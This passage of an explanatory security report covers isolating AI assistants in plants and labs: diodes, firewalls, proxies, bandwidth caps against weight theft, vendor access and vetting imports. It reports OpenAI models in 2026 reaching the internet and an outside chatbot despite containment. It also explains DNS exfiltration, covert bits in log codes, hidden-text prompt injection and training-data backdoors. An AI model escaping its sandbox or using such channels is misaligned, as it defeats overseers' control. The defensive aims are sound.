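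This example convincingly illustrates how the system should work, but it is only one case, and the developers examined it after the event. They have no measurements of whether the assistant saves engineers time or keeps the plants running longer, partly because the plants are isolated and site rules don't allow usage data to leave.

### Why read-only does not mean one-way

To read a measurement, the assistant's server has to send the historian a request. Data therefore travels in both directions, and the historian has to process whatever the server sends. An intruder on the server could find a password with wider permissions, or exploit a flaw in how the historian handles requests. The Slammer worm used a flaw of this kind to take over database servers without write permission.

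A firewall rule that only lets the plant start connections has a similar limit, since replies still come in. *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and its partners, recommends this rule for all connections with an OT environment. The rule is sensible because the plant doesn't have to leave an entry point open to outsiders.

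| Arrangement | What can travel towards the historian | What enforces the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Connections start only from the plant | Replies, which may contain harmful data | Firewall rules |
| Read-only account | Requests for data | Account permissions and the historian's software |
| Outward diode | Nothing over that link | Missing hardware |

The term "data diode" can refer to software as well as hardware, as it does in Cogent DataHub's documentation. A buyer should therefore ask what would stop data from flowing backwards if an attacker controlled the software at both ends.

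A diode prevents the assistant from querying the historian. The usual solution is to copy the historian's data continuously through the diode to a second database, which the assistant can search freely. *Data Diodes* (Niedermaier, 2026), a set of teaching notes, calls this database a replica historian. Someone has to decide in advance what to copy, though. If the plant in the October 2025 trip had copied the valve's commands but not its measured positions, the replica could not have shown that the valve was stuck.

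The read-only link is easier to justify at the gas plants, which Fu and Gabriel describe as air-gapped, because an outsider has few ways to reach the server. The invented plant's server has a vendor support line, so an intruder is more likely to reach it. The plant therefore installs an outward diode between the historian and a replica on the assistant's side, and copies all the measurements across so that technicians don't have to predict which ones they will need.

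### Carrying the advice back to the control room

The diode stops the assistant from sending commands, but its advice can still affect the plant through the people who read it. Suppose the assistant attributes a pump's overheating to a worn bearing and recommends running the pump at 70% speed until the repair. The technician writes this in a work request, with the supporting readings and manual pages. An engineer reviews the request, and if the engineer approves it, an operator in the control room changes the speed and watches the temperature. CISA recommends this general approach of putting an AI system's suggestions through the plant's existing process for approving changes.

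A person can pass on much less data than a cable can. An attacker who controls the assistant can't send a worm through a conversation, and has to make the false advice plausible enough to convince both the engineer and the operator. But this protection disappears if the technician carries a settings file on a memory stick. The technician should pass on the advice in words and numbers, and the operator should enter any new value by hand and check that it is within the pump's safe range.

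The engineer's review can still miss several kinds of error. If a faulty sensor caused the assistant's mistake, checking the same reading again will appear to confirm the wrong answer. CISA suggests training staff to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as a separate vibration or temperature sensor, a voltage reading or their own senses. In this case, someone could go to the pump and listen to the bearing.

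Omissions are harder to catch, because the engineer sees only what the assistant included. GE Vernova's system returns at most 150 items from a trace and records whether it cut the result short. An engineer who overlooks that warning could rule out a cause that the software never reached.

Frequent false alarms can also make people careless. Suppose technicians ask the assistant to assess 1,000 sets of pump readings, 10 of which show a real fault. If it recognises 90% of the faults and wrongly reports a fault in 5% of the healthy sets, it will give nine correct warnings and about 50 false ones. With only about 15% of warnings correct, technicians may start to dismiss them. For this reason, CISA advises owners to compare an AI system's false alarms with the number of real faults.

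If the assistant's advice is nearly always right, the engineer may stop reviewing it carefully. CISA also warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills to run equipment without it. An engineer who has lost those skills might approve bad advice because they can't recognise it. The plant can reduce this risk by having engineers diagnose some faults before they see the assistant's answer.

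## Controlling a connection that must carry traffic both ways

A data diode won't work on a vendor's remote support connection, because the engineer has to send commands to the server and see how it responds. Many simpler links also need replies. For instance, two computers that encrypt their traffic normally have to agree on keys before either can send data. A facility that keeps such a link has to rely on several weaker controls, each of which catches some of what the others miss.

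### From the server to the outside

The hypothetical plant sends a copy of its logs to a security company that watches for intruders. Suppose a technician logs in to the maintenance assistant, and the server records the login for the security company.

The record first reaches a firewall that blocks everything unless a rule permits it. NCSC recommends this default even for the firewall software on individual machines, and wants suppliers to help write the exceptions. Blocking by default stops traffic that nobody planned, such as the usage reports found in the plant's inventory. It tends to fail because of its exceptions, such as a port that an engineer opens for an afternoon's test and forgets to close. The rules can also have gaps. Many machines use both IPv4, the older internet addressing system, and IPv6, the newer one, and a firewall with rules for only one may leave the other open.

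The exceptions make up the allowlist. Each should specify who may connect, to which machine and with what kind of traffic, so that malicious software can't simply send data to its maker. An allowlist fails when a permitted destination does more than the owner realised, as the relaying service did in EchoLeak. Cloud hosting creates a similar problem, because one IP address may serve thousands of websites, including one the attacker controls.

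The plant's allowlist lets the server reach the security company only through an authenticated proxy, a separate machine that checks the sender's credential and then opens its own connection to the destination. The proxy is in a demilitarised zone (DMZ), a buffer network between the plant's own network and the outside. An unknown program on the server can't use the proxy without a credential, but an attacker who takes over the logging software gets its credential too. If several machines share one credential, the proxy's records won't show which machine sent what.

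The proxy needs the security company's numerical address, but ordinary name lookups can leak data. A program can hide stolen data as a string of characters in front of a domain name the attacker owns, then look up the combined name. The local lookup server forwards the query, which carries the data to the attacker's lookup server. The plant prevents this by storing the one address the proxy needs in a file and blocking all outside lookups. But if the security company changes its address, the logs stop arriving until somebody edits the file.

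On a link between networks of different sensitivity, a cross-domain guard examines the record itself, which none of these controls does. NCSC advises checking messages against a "known good" schema, a description of the fields a message may contain and the values each may take. This can block attacks that a filter for known attacks would miss, because anything that doesn't match the schema is rejected. The check should also decode what is inside a field. For example, a field may contain base64, which writes any data as ordinary characters, and a check that only counts the characters could let a malicious program through.

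NCSC's definition of a cross-domain solution requires, at a minimum, that hardware verify the structure of untrusted content before any software on the trusted side reads it, because a malformed file can exploit flaws in that software. Some designers install two diodes pointing in opposite directions and let ordinary software on the trusted side process whatever arrives. NCSC calls this an "anti-pattern", a design to avoid.

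A device that inspects encrypted traffic has to decrypt it, so anyone who takes over the device can read and possibly alter the messages. The plant accepts this risk at its proxy, which handles only log records.

A strict record format can greatly slow the theft of data. Suppose the proxy adds the time to each record itself, and an intruder on the server can choose only the event code, from 16 options such as "login" or "restart". Each choice conveys 4 bits, because 2^4 = 16. If the proxy accepts at most 1,000 records a day, the intruder can send out 4,000 bits, or 500 bytes, a day. A 10 kB file of credentials would take 20 days, though a 20-character password would need only 40 records.

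This works for log records and measurements, but not for a vendor's service bulletins or questions to a language model. A guard can confirm that a bulletin contains only plain text, but it can't reliably detect whether a sentence in it will mislead the model.

The record then passes a rate limit, which caps how much data can leave per second, and the firewall logs the transfer. Logging helps stop an attack only if somebody reads the log in time to act. An intruder may also alter logs on a machine they control, so the plant should keep copies elsewhere. NCSC advises working out how attackers might exploit a system and then designing alerts for those attacks. This is easier in a plant than in an office because plant traffic varies little. If the server normally sends 5 MB of logs a day, 50 MB should stand out. But staff sometimes switch off alerts during maintenance to avoid false alarms, and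 NCSC warns that attackers may use this to hide.

### Permitted services are exposed too

Whoever takes over a permitted service can reach everything the service can. The plant's proxy contacts outside systems on the server's behalf, and it processes data from that server, which an intruder may already control. In July 2026, OpenAI's models reached the internet through an internal package service that the company had provided partly to avoid giving them direct access.

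The best design prevents any single compromised workload (a job running on a computer) or supporting service from opening a path outside. OpenAI's new controls apply this rule to paths into other internal networks as well as the internet. The company also removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced standing privileges (access rights that remain in force even when nobody needs them).

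An owner can test a design by assuming, for each machine in turn, that an attacker fully controls it, and listing what the attacker can reach without breaking into anything else. In the invented plant, an attacker on the assistant's server can read the manuals and the replica historian, but can send out only log records in the fixed format. An attacker on the proxy can send anything to the security company's machine, but has little to send because the firewall doesn't let the proxy open connections to the server or the replica.

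A compromised firewall is the hardest case to guard against, because the attacker can rewrite its rules. The plant therefore sets up a second firewall on the server itself, which also blocks all traffic by default. This helps only if the two firewalls are independent. If they share an administrator password, an attacker who steals it can control both.

### An isolated language model at a German hospital

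University Hospital Bonn built a system along these lines so that its radiologists could use a language model on real patient records. *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* describes the design and a one-week trial. The system runs on a single server with eight AI chips, inside software compartments called containers, which the team divided among three network zones:

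- The entry zone accepts connections only from the hospital's internal network.
- The internal zone holds the chat page and the model, and has no route to outside networks.
- An optional exit zone holds narrow openings, which the team calls airlocks, to services such as the hospital's central login system.

The host operating system, which runs underneath the containers, enforces the egress rules, so an attacker who takes over the chat page can't change them without also breaking out of the page's container. The rules cover both IPv4 and IPv6, and each airlock leads only to specific private addresses.

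The team planned for several kinds of attack, including malicious code in the model's files and an intruder who hides data in login requests. A dedicated proxy handles those requests, contacts only the permitted address and checks the login system's certificate, a digital proof of identity. An intruder may still be able to smuggle out some data, but it would reach only the login system, which the intruder would then have to take over as well.

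Automated tests check that the containers can't reach public addresses, that the firewall rules match the design exactly and that no unexpected ports are open. The team can repeat the tests after each update. A monitor also shuts containers down if a forbidden path opens while the system is running. Shutting down makes sense for a text assistant, because radiologists can write reports without it, but it could be dangerous in software that controls a patient's treatment.

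The system passed every test, and the monitor detected no outside connections during the trial in July 2025. This is good evidence that the rules worked as the team intended. It is weaker evidence that they would stop a skilled attacker, because the team wrote the tests itself and a week without outside connections shows little about how the rules would perform under a determined attack, although the hospital's information security officer also required a live audit. The host is still a weak point, because an attacker who controlled it could rewrite the egress rules. A firewall on a separate machine would add another barrier.

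In the trial, 22 radiologists used the open-weights model DeepSeek-R1 with ten ready-made prompts. Their median rating for stability was 10 out of 10, although the system never had to handle more than two requests at once. A critical error was one that could harm a patient if nobody corrected it. The radiologists reported none in six of the ten tasks, including correcting grammar and simplifying reports for patients, but 3 of the 16 who asked the model to write a report's conclusion saw at least one. Translation got the highest quality rating, 9.5, but only two people tried it. No independent panel checked the answers, so the radiologists may have missed some errors.

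The hospital now offers the system to its more than 10,000 employees. Its data protection officer limited chat storage to 30 days. The works council, which represents employees, agreed on condition that the hospital would not collect usage statistics to monitor staff. That protects privacy, but it may make it harder to spot employees who misuse the system.

The team suggests that the same design could confine AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. It argues that an agent working only with internal clinical databases handles trusted data, which lowers the risk of prompt injection. This seems too optimistic, because hospital records often include letters and reports that other people wrote. The egress rules are a better reason for confidence, since they block the outbound channel even if hidden instructions get in.

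### What a bandwidth cap can protect

A cap on outgoing bandwidth can protect a large file even if an intruder has defeated the other controls. The time needed to send a file is:

time = size ÷ rate

One terabyte (TB) of model weights is 8 trillion bits. Sending it takes about 93 days at 1 megabit per second (Mbit/s) and 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit per second (Gbit/s). The other sizes in the table are invented examples.

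| What leaves | Size | At 1 Mbit/s | At 1 Gbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large model's weights | 1 TB | 93 days | 2.2 hours |
| The same weights, compressed to a quarter | 250 GB | 23 days | 33 minutes |
| A small model's weights | 8 GB | 18 hours | 64 seconds |
| A plant's network diagrams | 20 MB | 2.7 minutes | 0.16 seconds |
| A file of credentials | 10 kB | 0.08 seconds | 0.00008 seconds |

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes caps of this kind on the computing environments that hold the company's weights. Anthropic called them preliminary and more experimental than its other new security measures. It expected to lower the caps over time, until a thief would find it very difficult to copy the weights before being noticed, and said it might eventually have to move the weights to air-gapped networks. Introducing the caps also forced staff to find out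 what data was leaving the company's systems, which improved their ability to detect attacks. The wider set of protections was meant to guard against criminals and other less capable attackers, but not states that specifically target the company.

In the draft SL5 standard, hardware enforces the cap at the boundary of each Weight Enclave. The cap is meant to work even if nobody notices the attempt. Thiergart and colleagues haven't set a figure for it, because the right limit depends on the size of the model and on the attacker.

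If the defence does depend on detection, the cap has to leave people enough time to respond. Under OpenAI's rules from August 2026, staff should get an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system finding worrying behaviour by a model. For the most serious alerts, they should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In that hour, a thief could take 450 GB at 1 Gbit/s but only 450 MB at 1 Mbit/s. Responses can also be slower than planned. The OpenAI model that reached an outside chatbot in September carried on for nearly two and a half hours, long enough to send the full terabyte at 1 Gbit/s.

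Low caps are practical because text takes little bandwidth. The Bonn system wrote about 25 tokens (words or parts of words) per second. At roughly four characters per token, that is 800 bits per second, so a 1 Mbit/s link could carry more than 1,000 such answers at once, ignoring the extra data that network protocols add. This is plenty for a research team, but a public service writing a million answers at once would need about 0.8 Gbit/s. At that rate, the weights could be copied out in under three hours.

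Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the cap works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to leave. To save bandwidth, they suggest removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers and keeping data-intensive systems inside the enclave.

A thief may be able to shrink the file by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, which cuts it to a quarter of its size, usually with some loss of quality. Bonn's team compressed its model's weights to fit them on its server. If five enclaves hold copies of the same weights, an intruder in all five could also take a fifth from each, reducing the time needed from 93 days to about 19. An owner should therefore base the cap on the smallest useful version of the model and count the outbound traffic from all the enclaves together.

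A cap can't protect small secrets, such as passwords or a few pages describing a new training method. It also won't stop somebody from training a copy of the model on its ordinary answers, or an AI system from attacking outside computers with short commands. A strict message format protects small secrets much better. The 10 kB credentials file crosses a 1 Mbit/s link in 0.08 seconds, but would take 20 days to leave through the plant's event codes.

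### Letting the vendor in

A fixed format would be too restrictive for the support line, because an engineer needs to type commands and see the results. The plant has to control who uses the line, when, and what they can reach.

Some facilities give each vendor a VPN connection into their network. NCSC warns that if the network has no internal divisions, a contractor who connects to one machine may be able to reach all the others. It recommends a broker, an intermediate computer in a DMZ that relays the vendor's connection to the equipment. Several vendors can share one broker. A session at the invented plant works as follows:

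1. A technician opens the session from inside. The assistant's server connects outward to the broker, so it doesn't need a port open to the internet.
2. The vendor's engineer logs in to the broker with a personal account and a physical security key. A fake login page can't capture the key, and the log shows who made each change.
3. The broker passes the engineer's typing to the assistant's server and the server's screen back to the engineer. It does not allow file transfers or connections to other machines.
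4. The broker records the session while the technician watches, ready to end it.
5. The session closes after four hours at most. The technician then disconnects the line and checks that the engineer hasn't left behind a new account or a remote-access program.

The connection from inside, the temporary access and the personal accounts follow NCSC's advice. The recording, the four-hour limit and the ban on file transfers were added for the invented plant. Anthropic employees who need access to model weights follow a similar procedure. They must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically.

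Opening the line only on request greatly reduces the time it is exposed. With six four-hour sessions a year, the line is open for 24 hours, or about 0.3% of the time. The risk probably falls by much less, because an attacker who already controls the vendor's computer can wait for the next session. The earlier break-even calculation therefore assumed only a tenfold reduction in risk.

NCSC advises that an administrator's computer should be at least as trustworthy as the system it manages, and a laptop that the engineer also uses for email probably won't meet this standard. The plant could have the engineer work through a plant-owned computer behind the broker. A compromised laptop could still send harmful commands through that computer, but it would have no direct connection to the server.

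If a vendor reports a breach, the plant can cut off that vendor and leave the others connected. The NCSC advises checking beforehand whether the contract lets the plant switch from remote to on-site support.

Some facilities also keep a "break-glass" account, which bypasses the usual controls in a safety emergency. NCSC says any attempt to use one should trigger the highest level of alarm. The invented plant doesn't need one for its assistant, since technicians can go back to paper manuals if the assistant fails.

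### A minimal rule set for the plant assistant

The plant can now write its rules. The figures are invented, and each row gives the machine that opens the connection first.

| From | To | What the rule permits |
|---|---|---|
| Diode's receiving proxy | Replica historian | Plant measurements in a fixed format |
| Technicians' computers | Assistant's server | Questions and answers, after a staff login |
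| Assistant's server | Replica historian | Requests to read data |
| Assistant's server | Plant's login and time servers | Password checks and time signals, at fixed addresses |
| Assistant's server | Log proxy | Up to 1,000 fixed-format records a day |
| Log proxy | One machine at the security company | Log records, at no more than 10 kbit/s |
| Assistant's server | Support broker | Screen and typing, for up to four hours after a technician opens the session |
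| Vendor's engineer | Support broker | A personal login with a security key, during an open session |
| Anything else | Anywhere | Nothing; the firewall refuses and logs the attempt |

The first row covers only the receiving side of the diode. Software updates and new manuals have no row because staff carry them in by hand. The rules also stop technicians' screens from loading pictures from the vendor's website through the assistant, which closes the path that an attacker could have used by hiding a paragraph in a service bulletin.

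Each rule should have an owner and a review date, so that temporary exceptions don't become permanent. The plant also needs to check that the log allowance is large enough for a busy day, because if the proxy rejects records, the security company could miss the most important ones.

The support session is the largest remaining route for data to leave the plant. Even if the plant caps it at 1 Mbit/s, a four-hour session could carry 1.8 GB, which might include most of the plant's manuals. The plant therefore gives the support account permission to restart and repair the software, but not to open the manuals or query the replica historian. If a repair requires either, the technician looks up the information and decides what to tell the engineer.

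## Supplying models, data and updates to an isolated system

Staff at the invented plant use memory sticks to bring in software updates, new model versions and service bulletins, so these files never pass through the firewall, the proxy or the diode. The plant therefore has to check each file before anyone plugs a stick into the isolated system.

### The import procedure

Suppose the plant wants a newer version of the assistant's language model. Its procedure, also invented, has ten steps:

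1. **Request.** A technician writes down the file's name, version and publisher, and why the plant needs it.
2. **Download.** An IT engineer downloads the file on a computer that does no other work and has no link to the assistant's network.
3. **Signature and hash check.** The engineer confirms that the file is the one its publisher released.
4. **Malware scan.** Scanners from several companies look for known malicious code.
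5. **Safe format.** Where possible, the engineer converts the file to a format that can hold data but not programs.
6. **Quarantine.** The file waits for two weeks on a machine with no network, and the engineer then scans it again. In that time, somebody else may discover a problem with the release.
7. **Trial run.** The engineer loads the model on a spare server, asks it 50 questions with known answers, and watches for attempts to contact other machines.
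8. **Second approval.** A colleague who did not request the file reviews the results and decides whether to accept it.
9. **Transfer.** The engineer copies the approved file, and nothing else, onto a new drive. A technician checks the hash again before installing the file.
10. **Record.** The plant notes the hash, the source, both approvers, the drive and the date. If the publisher later withdraws the release, the plant can find every machine that has it.

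The second approval protects against a careless or dishonest employee. Thiergart and colleagues ask for the same protection for sensitive operations on model weights. They suggest enforcing it technically, for example by splitting a cryptographic key so that neither person can act alone.

A malware scan mainly catches code that somebody has already reported, so it is weak against new attacks. Converting a file to a safe format doesn't depend on recognising malicious code. In *消失的空氣邊界* (roughly, "The Vanishing Air Boundary"), 施 describes software that breaks a document into basic elements such as text, coordinates and pixels, leaves out embedded objects and macros (small programs inside documents), and builds a new file from the rest. 施 works for OPSWAT, which sells such software, but the principle is sound.

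Rebuilding doesn't work for a software update, because an update has to contain programs, so the plant relies more on the signature, the quarantine and the trial run. A trial run can still miss code that stays inactive until a certain date or until it reaches a certain machine.

### What a signature proves

A cryptographic hash works like the checksums that proxies calculate at a data diode, but if the hashing method is modern, nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. To sign a file, the publisher combines its hash with a secret number called a private key. Anyone can then check the signature with the matching public key.

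A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed that exact file. The signer may not be the publisher, because a thief can sign files with a stolen key. A file that the publisher did sign may still be harmful if an attacker inserted malicious code into the software before it was signed.

A signature also doesn't prove that a file's contents are true. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis demonstrated this when false but correctly signed documents misled their offline assistant. A signature doesn't prove that a file is current either. An old version with a known flaw still has a valid signature unless the publisher sets an expiry date, and an offline machine has to check that date against its own clock. The plant therefore compares the file's version number with the one in the request.

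The public key also has to come from somewhere trustworthy. If the plant downloads the key from the same website as the file, an attacker who controls the website can replace both. A hash on the download page has the same weakness. The plant gets the vendor's public key in person when it signs the contract, and keeps it on the checking computer.

### Attacks that crossed on memory sticks

The security company ESET (2021) compared all 17 sets of malicious tools then known to target air-gapped networks. The tools spanned 15 years, and all used USB drives to carry data in and out. More than 75% used malicious shortcut or autorun files on the drives, and all were designed for Windows computers, according to Urgent Communications' *USB devices the common denominator in all attacks on air-gapped systems*. Researchers have proposed many other ways to cross an air gap, but ESET knew of none that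 had been used in a publicly disclosed attack.

This is strong evidence that imports are the main remaining route into an isolated system, though it covers only attacks that somebody discovered and published. Investigators may find an infected drive more easily than a method that leaves no trace.

The best-known case is Stuxnet, a worm discovered in 2010 that travelled on USB drives. According to Hindustan Times' *Insider threats, network air gaps, secret rooms*, the security company Symantec found that a software flaw let Stuxnet start by itself from an infected drive. Most of the infected computers were in Iran, and the worm's makers had designed it to attack one particular industrial control system. The drive carried in everything the attack needed, so the worm could do its damage without anybody bringing data out.

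A malware scan would probably have missed Stuxnet before its discovery. Warning staff not to open strange files wouldn't have helped either, because the worm could infect a computer without anyone opening a file. The plant's transfer step would have had a better chance of stopping it if the checking computer did not run Windows. The worm could not have infected that computer, and the engineer would have copied only the approved files to a new drive. The transfer step would still have failed if one of the approved files had contained the worm.

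In a later case, infected drives carried data in both directions. ESET's *GoldenJackal APT group, with air-gap-capable tools, targets systems in Europe* (2024) describes a spy group that attacked a South Asian embassy in Belarus from August 2019, and a government organisation in a European Union country between May 2022 and March 2024. At the embassy, an infected drive carried a program disguised as a folder. If someone clicked on it inside the isolated network, it saved details of the computer to the drive. When someone next used the drive in an internet-connected computer, those details went to the attackers, who could send back more programs for the drive to carry into the isolated network.

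The attackers also wanted to steal files. ESET found the tool that sent files from the drive to the attackers, but not the one that must have copied them onto it from the isolated computers. It also never learned how the attackers got into the first internet-connected computer.

Two controls would probably have stopped the embassy attack. ESET recommends blocking programs from running directly from removable drives, which would have made the false folder harmless. The embassy could also have used separate drives for imports and exports, and never returned an import drive to a connected computer. The attackers might still have got one program in, but they could not have used that drive to learn what the program found or to bring out any files.

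This method is still in use. Zscaler's researchers found another campaign in December 2025, in which the North Korea-linked group APT37 used removable drives to carry commands into isolated systems and stolen data out. Infosecurity Magazine's *North Korea's APT37 Expands Toolkit to Breach Air-Gapped Networks* reports that five of the group's six tools were new to researchers.

Attackers don't need a drive if a network is less isolated than its owner believes. Centrum.cz's *Čínští hackeři pronikli do sítě bez přístupu k internetu* summarises a June 2026 report by the security company Sygnia on Velvet Ant, a Chinese espionage group. The group reached a network without internet access through a chain of servers that began with a public web server. The oldest traces dated from 2016. The network was not air-gapped under the NIST definition, because live connections led all the way into it.

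### Model files that run code

None of these attacks targeted an AI system, but AI systems need imports that carry their own risks, such as model files. These can be saved in pickle, a file format built into Python, the programming language behind much AI software. A program that loads a pickle file follows instructions in the file to rebuild its contents, and an attacker can add instructions that run other code. Loading a model can therefore infect the server.

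Safetensors, a newer format, holds only the weights and a description of how to arrange them. If a publisher offers only a pickle file, somebody has to convert it, usually by loading it. The plant's engineer would do this on the checking computer with the network unplugged, then erase the computer. Some models also come with their own program files, which the plant should refuse unless somebody has reviewed them as carefully as any other software.

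A safe file format protects the server, but the model may still misbehave, and nobody can predict its behavior in every situation by inspecting its billions of weights.

### Poisoned training data

An attacker can influence a model's weights by planting documents where a developer will collect training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how many documents this takes. In their main experiment, they trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights. To make the finished models write gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared, they added documents to the training data in which the phrase was followed by gibberish.

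About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, those documents made up roughly 0.00016% of the training text. People had often assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models much harder to poison.

The experiment trained models to write gibberish, which is a simple behaviour and easy to notice. It doesn't establish that 250 documents could teach a model something subtler, such as recommending an unsafe pump setting, or that the number stays the same for models much larger than 13 billion weights. But it does weaken the argument that a huge training set dilutes an attack enough to make it harmless.

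Spot checks are a poor defence against so few documents. Suppose a laboratory imports 10 million documents and 250 of them are poisoned. The chance that a random sample of 1,000 contains at least one is:

1 − (1 − 250/10,000,000)^1,000 ≈ 2.5%

For a 95% chance, staff would have to read about 120,000 documents, and they would still have to recognise the poisoned one.

The invented plant doesn't train its model, but whatever was in the publisher's training data still affects it. The plant's 50 trial questions would reveal a generally bad model, but they would almost certainly not include an attacker's trigger phrase.

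### Screening under the draft SL5 standard

The draft SL5 standard requires AI laboratories to receive all outside data in a staging area that is physically separate from their internal systems. Data that passes screening may move on, and the rest stays in quarantine. The rule covers everything a model might read, including prompts, code, configuration files, images and audio. Laboratories set their own screening thresholds, with stricter ones for riskier material such as training data.

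Thiergart and colleagues admit that reliable detection is still unsolved. They require laboratories to invest in research on it, but accept that the research may not produce the necessary breakthrough.

The draft is also inconsistent about how much data people should check. Its overview calls for both automated detection and human review before outside data leaves the staging area. The detailed rules require people to review only the data that the software flags or can't process, and allow them to check just a sample of that. So an attack that the software misses can enter without anyone having seen it. A laboratory should at least have people examine some of the data that the software passes.

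A language model used as the screener may also read text designed to mislead it. Thiergart and colleagues mention this danger for models that review code. The staging area is still useful because it prevents data from skipping the checks and gives staff somewhere to repeat them when better software becomes available.

### Documents with hidden instructions

An attacker needs far fewer than 250 documents to mislead an assistant that answers from an index. One service bulletin may be enough, because the software passes the bulletin's text directly to the model.

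The plant's safe-format step can help reveal the white text on a white page described earlier. Converting the bulletin to plain text removes its colours and font sizes, so a reviewer sees every word that the model will see. The engineer can also make a picture of each page and run text recognition on it, which should pick up only what a person could read. Any passage that appears in the extracted text but not in the text-recognition version deserves a closer look. The plant should not put the text-recognition version in the index, since a misread digit in a pressure limit could be dangerous.

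These checks don't catch a false statement in visible text, so the plant needs an engineer to compare the new bulletin with the previous one and question any changed values. Some errors will still get through. The firewall rules limit the damage because the assistant has almost no way to send data out, but it can still give a technician bad advice.

### Substitutes for the live internet

An isolated system can often work with copies of what it would otherwise look up. The simplest arrangement is a local package store, which holds software components that the facility has already checked. Staff should bring these components in, and the store should not fetch missing ones from the internet on request. A store that does so has an external connection, and every machine that uses the store depends on that connection. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that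 the company's models exploited vulnerabilities in shared infrastructure to reach the internet in July.

A local store also helps after an attack. Velvet Ant had replaced parts of the login software on the isolated servers, and a mistake in removing them could have locked out the real administrators. Centrum.cz reports that the repair team could not download clean replacements, because the network had no internet connection. The team had to build a replica of the infrastructure and test each repair there first. A facility that keeps clean copies of its software offline can begin repairs sooner, provided that intruders can't alter the copies.

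The technicians who use the plant assistant mostly need manuals, so copies of the documents are enough. Copies go out of date, though, so the assistant should give the revision date of any manual it uses.

OpenAI's substitute is much more ambitious. The company wants its models to learn to browse and search the web and use applications, and many of them are meant to power agents that do these things for users. Engadget reports that the stored copy of the web OpenAI described in October 2026, which it calls an "offline world", consists of indexed and cached pages. Models can still use browsers and coding tools there, but they may communicate only with authorised agents.

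Besides improving security, a stored copy of the web lets researchers give two models exactly the same pages and compare what they do. It also prevents a model that behaves badly from damaging a real website. But models can't practise on pages that nobody copied, or learn how live sites respond to their actions. Copying the web also copies its poisoned pages and hidden instructions.

OpenAI considers live access unnecessary for training and for "most evaluation", so some tests may still need it. The offline copy also works only as long as the models can't leave it. According to the company statement in ETV Bharat, the model that reached an outside chatbot on 20 September did so from inside the copy.

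### Training a small model on site

A facility that distrusts imported models could train its own. In *Towards Secure and Private Language Models for Nuclear Power Plants*, Anwar, de Costa and colleagues (2025) tried this with a single graphics processor, the type of chip most AI systems run on. All four researchers have ties to Ontario Power Generation, a Canadian nuclear operator, or to Dalhousie University. They wanted a method a nuclear organisation could use without sending sensitive documents to a cloud company.

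The researchers trained the model from scratch on one openly available textbook, *Essential CANDU*, which has more than 20 chapters on Canada's CANDU reactors. They used about 80% of the text for training, 10% for checks during training and 10% for a final test. The model has 12 layers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which implies roughly 120 to 160 million weights. It learned some nuclear vocabulary, but its sentences were sometimes incoherent.

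The small amount of text is a likely reason. A common rule of thumb is about 20 tokens of training text per weight, or at least 2.4 billion tokens for a model of this size. Even a very long textbook has perhaps one or two million. The model's input is also limited to 256 tokens, less than a page of a manual, so several retrieved passages would not fit alongside a technician's question.

Anwar and colleagues present the work as evidence that in-house training is feasible, and name more data and further training on instructions as next steps. It is feasible in that the computer can do the training, but the resulting model isn't close to a useful maintenance assistant. Because the textbook was public, the project also did not test how to protect confidential training material.

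A plant that trains its own model on site would still have to import the training software and any outside text. Most plants would do better to import one capable open-weights model, check it carefully and let it answer from an index, as GE Vernova's assistant answers from its graph of control signals.

### How long a patch can wait

Every import could bring in an attack, but a plant that imports nothing leaves the known flaws in its software unpatched. The Slammer worm infected the network at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant by exploiting a flaw for which a patch had been available for more than six months.

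A simple model helps to find a reasonable interval. Let *r* be the chance that one import brings in an attack that the checks miss. Let *c* be the extra yearly chance of a breach for each month that patches wait on average. If the plant imports every *T* months, it makes 12/*T* imports a year, and an average patch waits *T*/2 months for the next one. When the risks are small, the yearly total is about:

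12*r*/*T* + *cT*/2

This is lowest when *T* = √(24*r*/*c*). With the invented values *r* = 0.06% and *c* = 0.16%, the best interval is three months.

| Interval between imports | Yearly risk from imports | Yearly risk from waiting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.72% | 0.08% | 0.80% |
| 3 months | 0.24% | 0.24% | 0.48% |
| 6 months | 0.12% | 0.48% | 0.60% |
| 12 months | 0.06% | 0.96% | 1.02% |

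Going from three months to six adds little risk, so the plant doesn't need precise values for *r* and *c*. The three weeks of checks would add the same small amount to every row.

Such slow patching is reasonable because the server is isolated. If anyone on the internet could reach it, *c* might be 100 times higher, and the best interval would fall to about nine days. The plant should therefore patch its log proxy and support broker much sooner than the assistant's server, because both communicate with outside computers.

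The average also covers patches that differ widely in urgency. A flaw in the software that opens imported documents is urgent even on an isolated server, since an attacker can reach it with a document, while a flaw in a web feature that the plant has switched off can be fixed later.

For each quarterly import in 2027, the plant begins downloading three weeks before the delivery date. The first download is on 11 January, the quarantine ends on 25 January, the trial run takes the rest of that week, and the approved files go in on 1 February. The full schedule, which is also invented, is:

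| Item | Delivery dates in 2027 | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| Patches for the assistant's server | 1 February, 3 May, 2 August, 1 November | Within seven days if an attacker could reach the flaw through an import or a permitted connection |
| Manuals and service bulletins | First Monday of each month, from 4 January | Urgent safety bulletins go to technicians on paper the same day |
| New language model | 2 August | Earlier only if the current model has a serious fault |
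| Licence file | 1 November, for a licence that ends on 31 December | None |
| Patches for the log proxy and support broker | Every Monday | Within 24 hours if attackers are already using the flaw |

The plant can accept manuals more often than software because it converts them to plain text, which makes each delivery less risky. An urgent patch skips most of the quarantine but still goes through the signature check, the trial run and the second approval. The plant keeps the previous version of everything it replaces so it can restore it if an update causes trouble.

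### Taking results out and wiping the media

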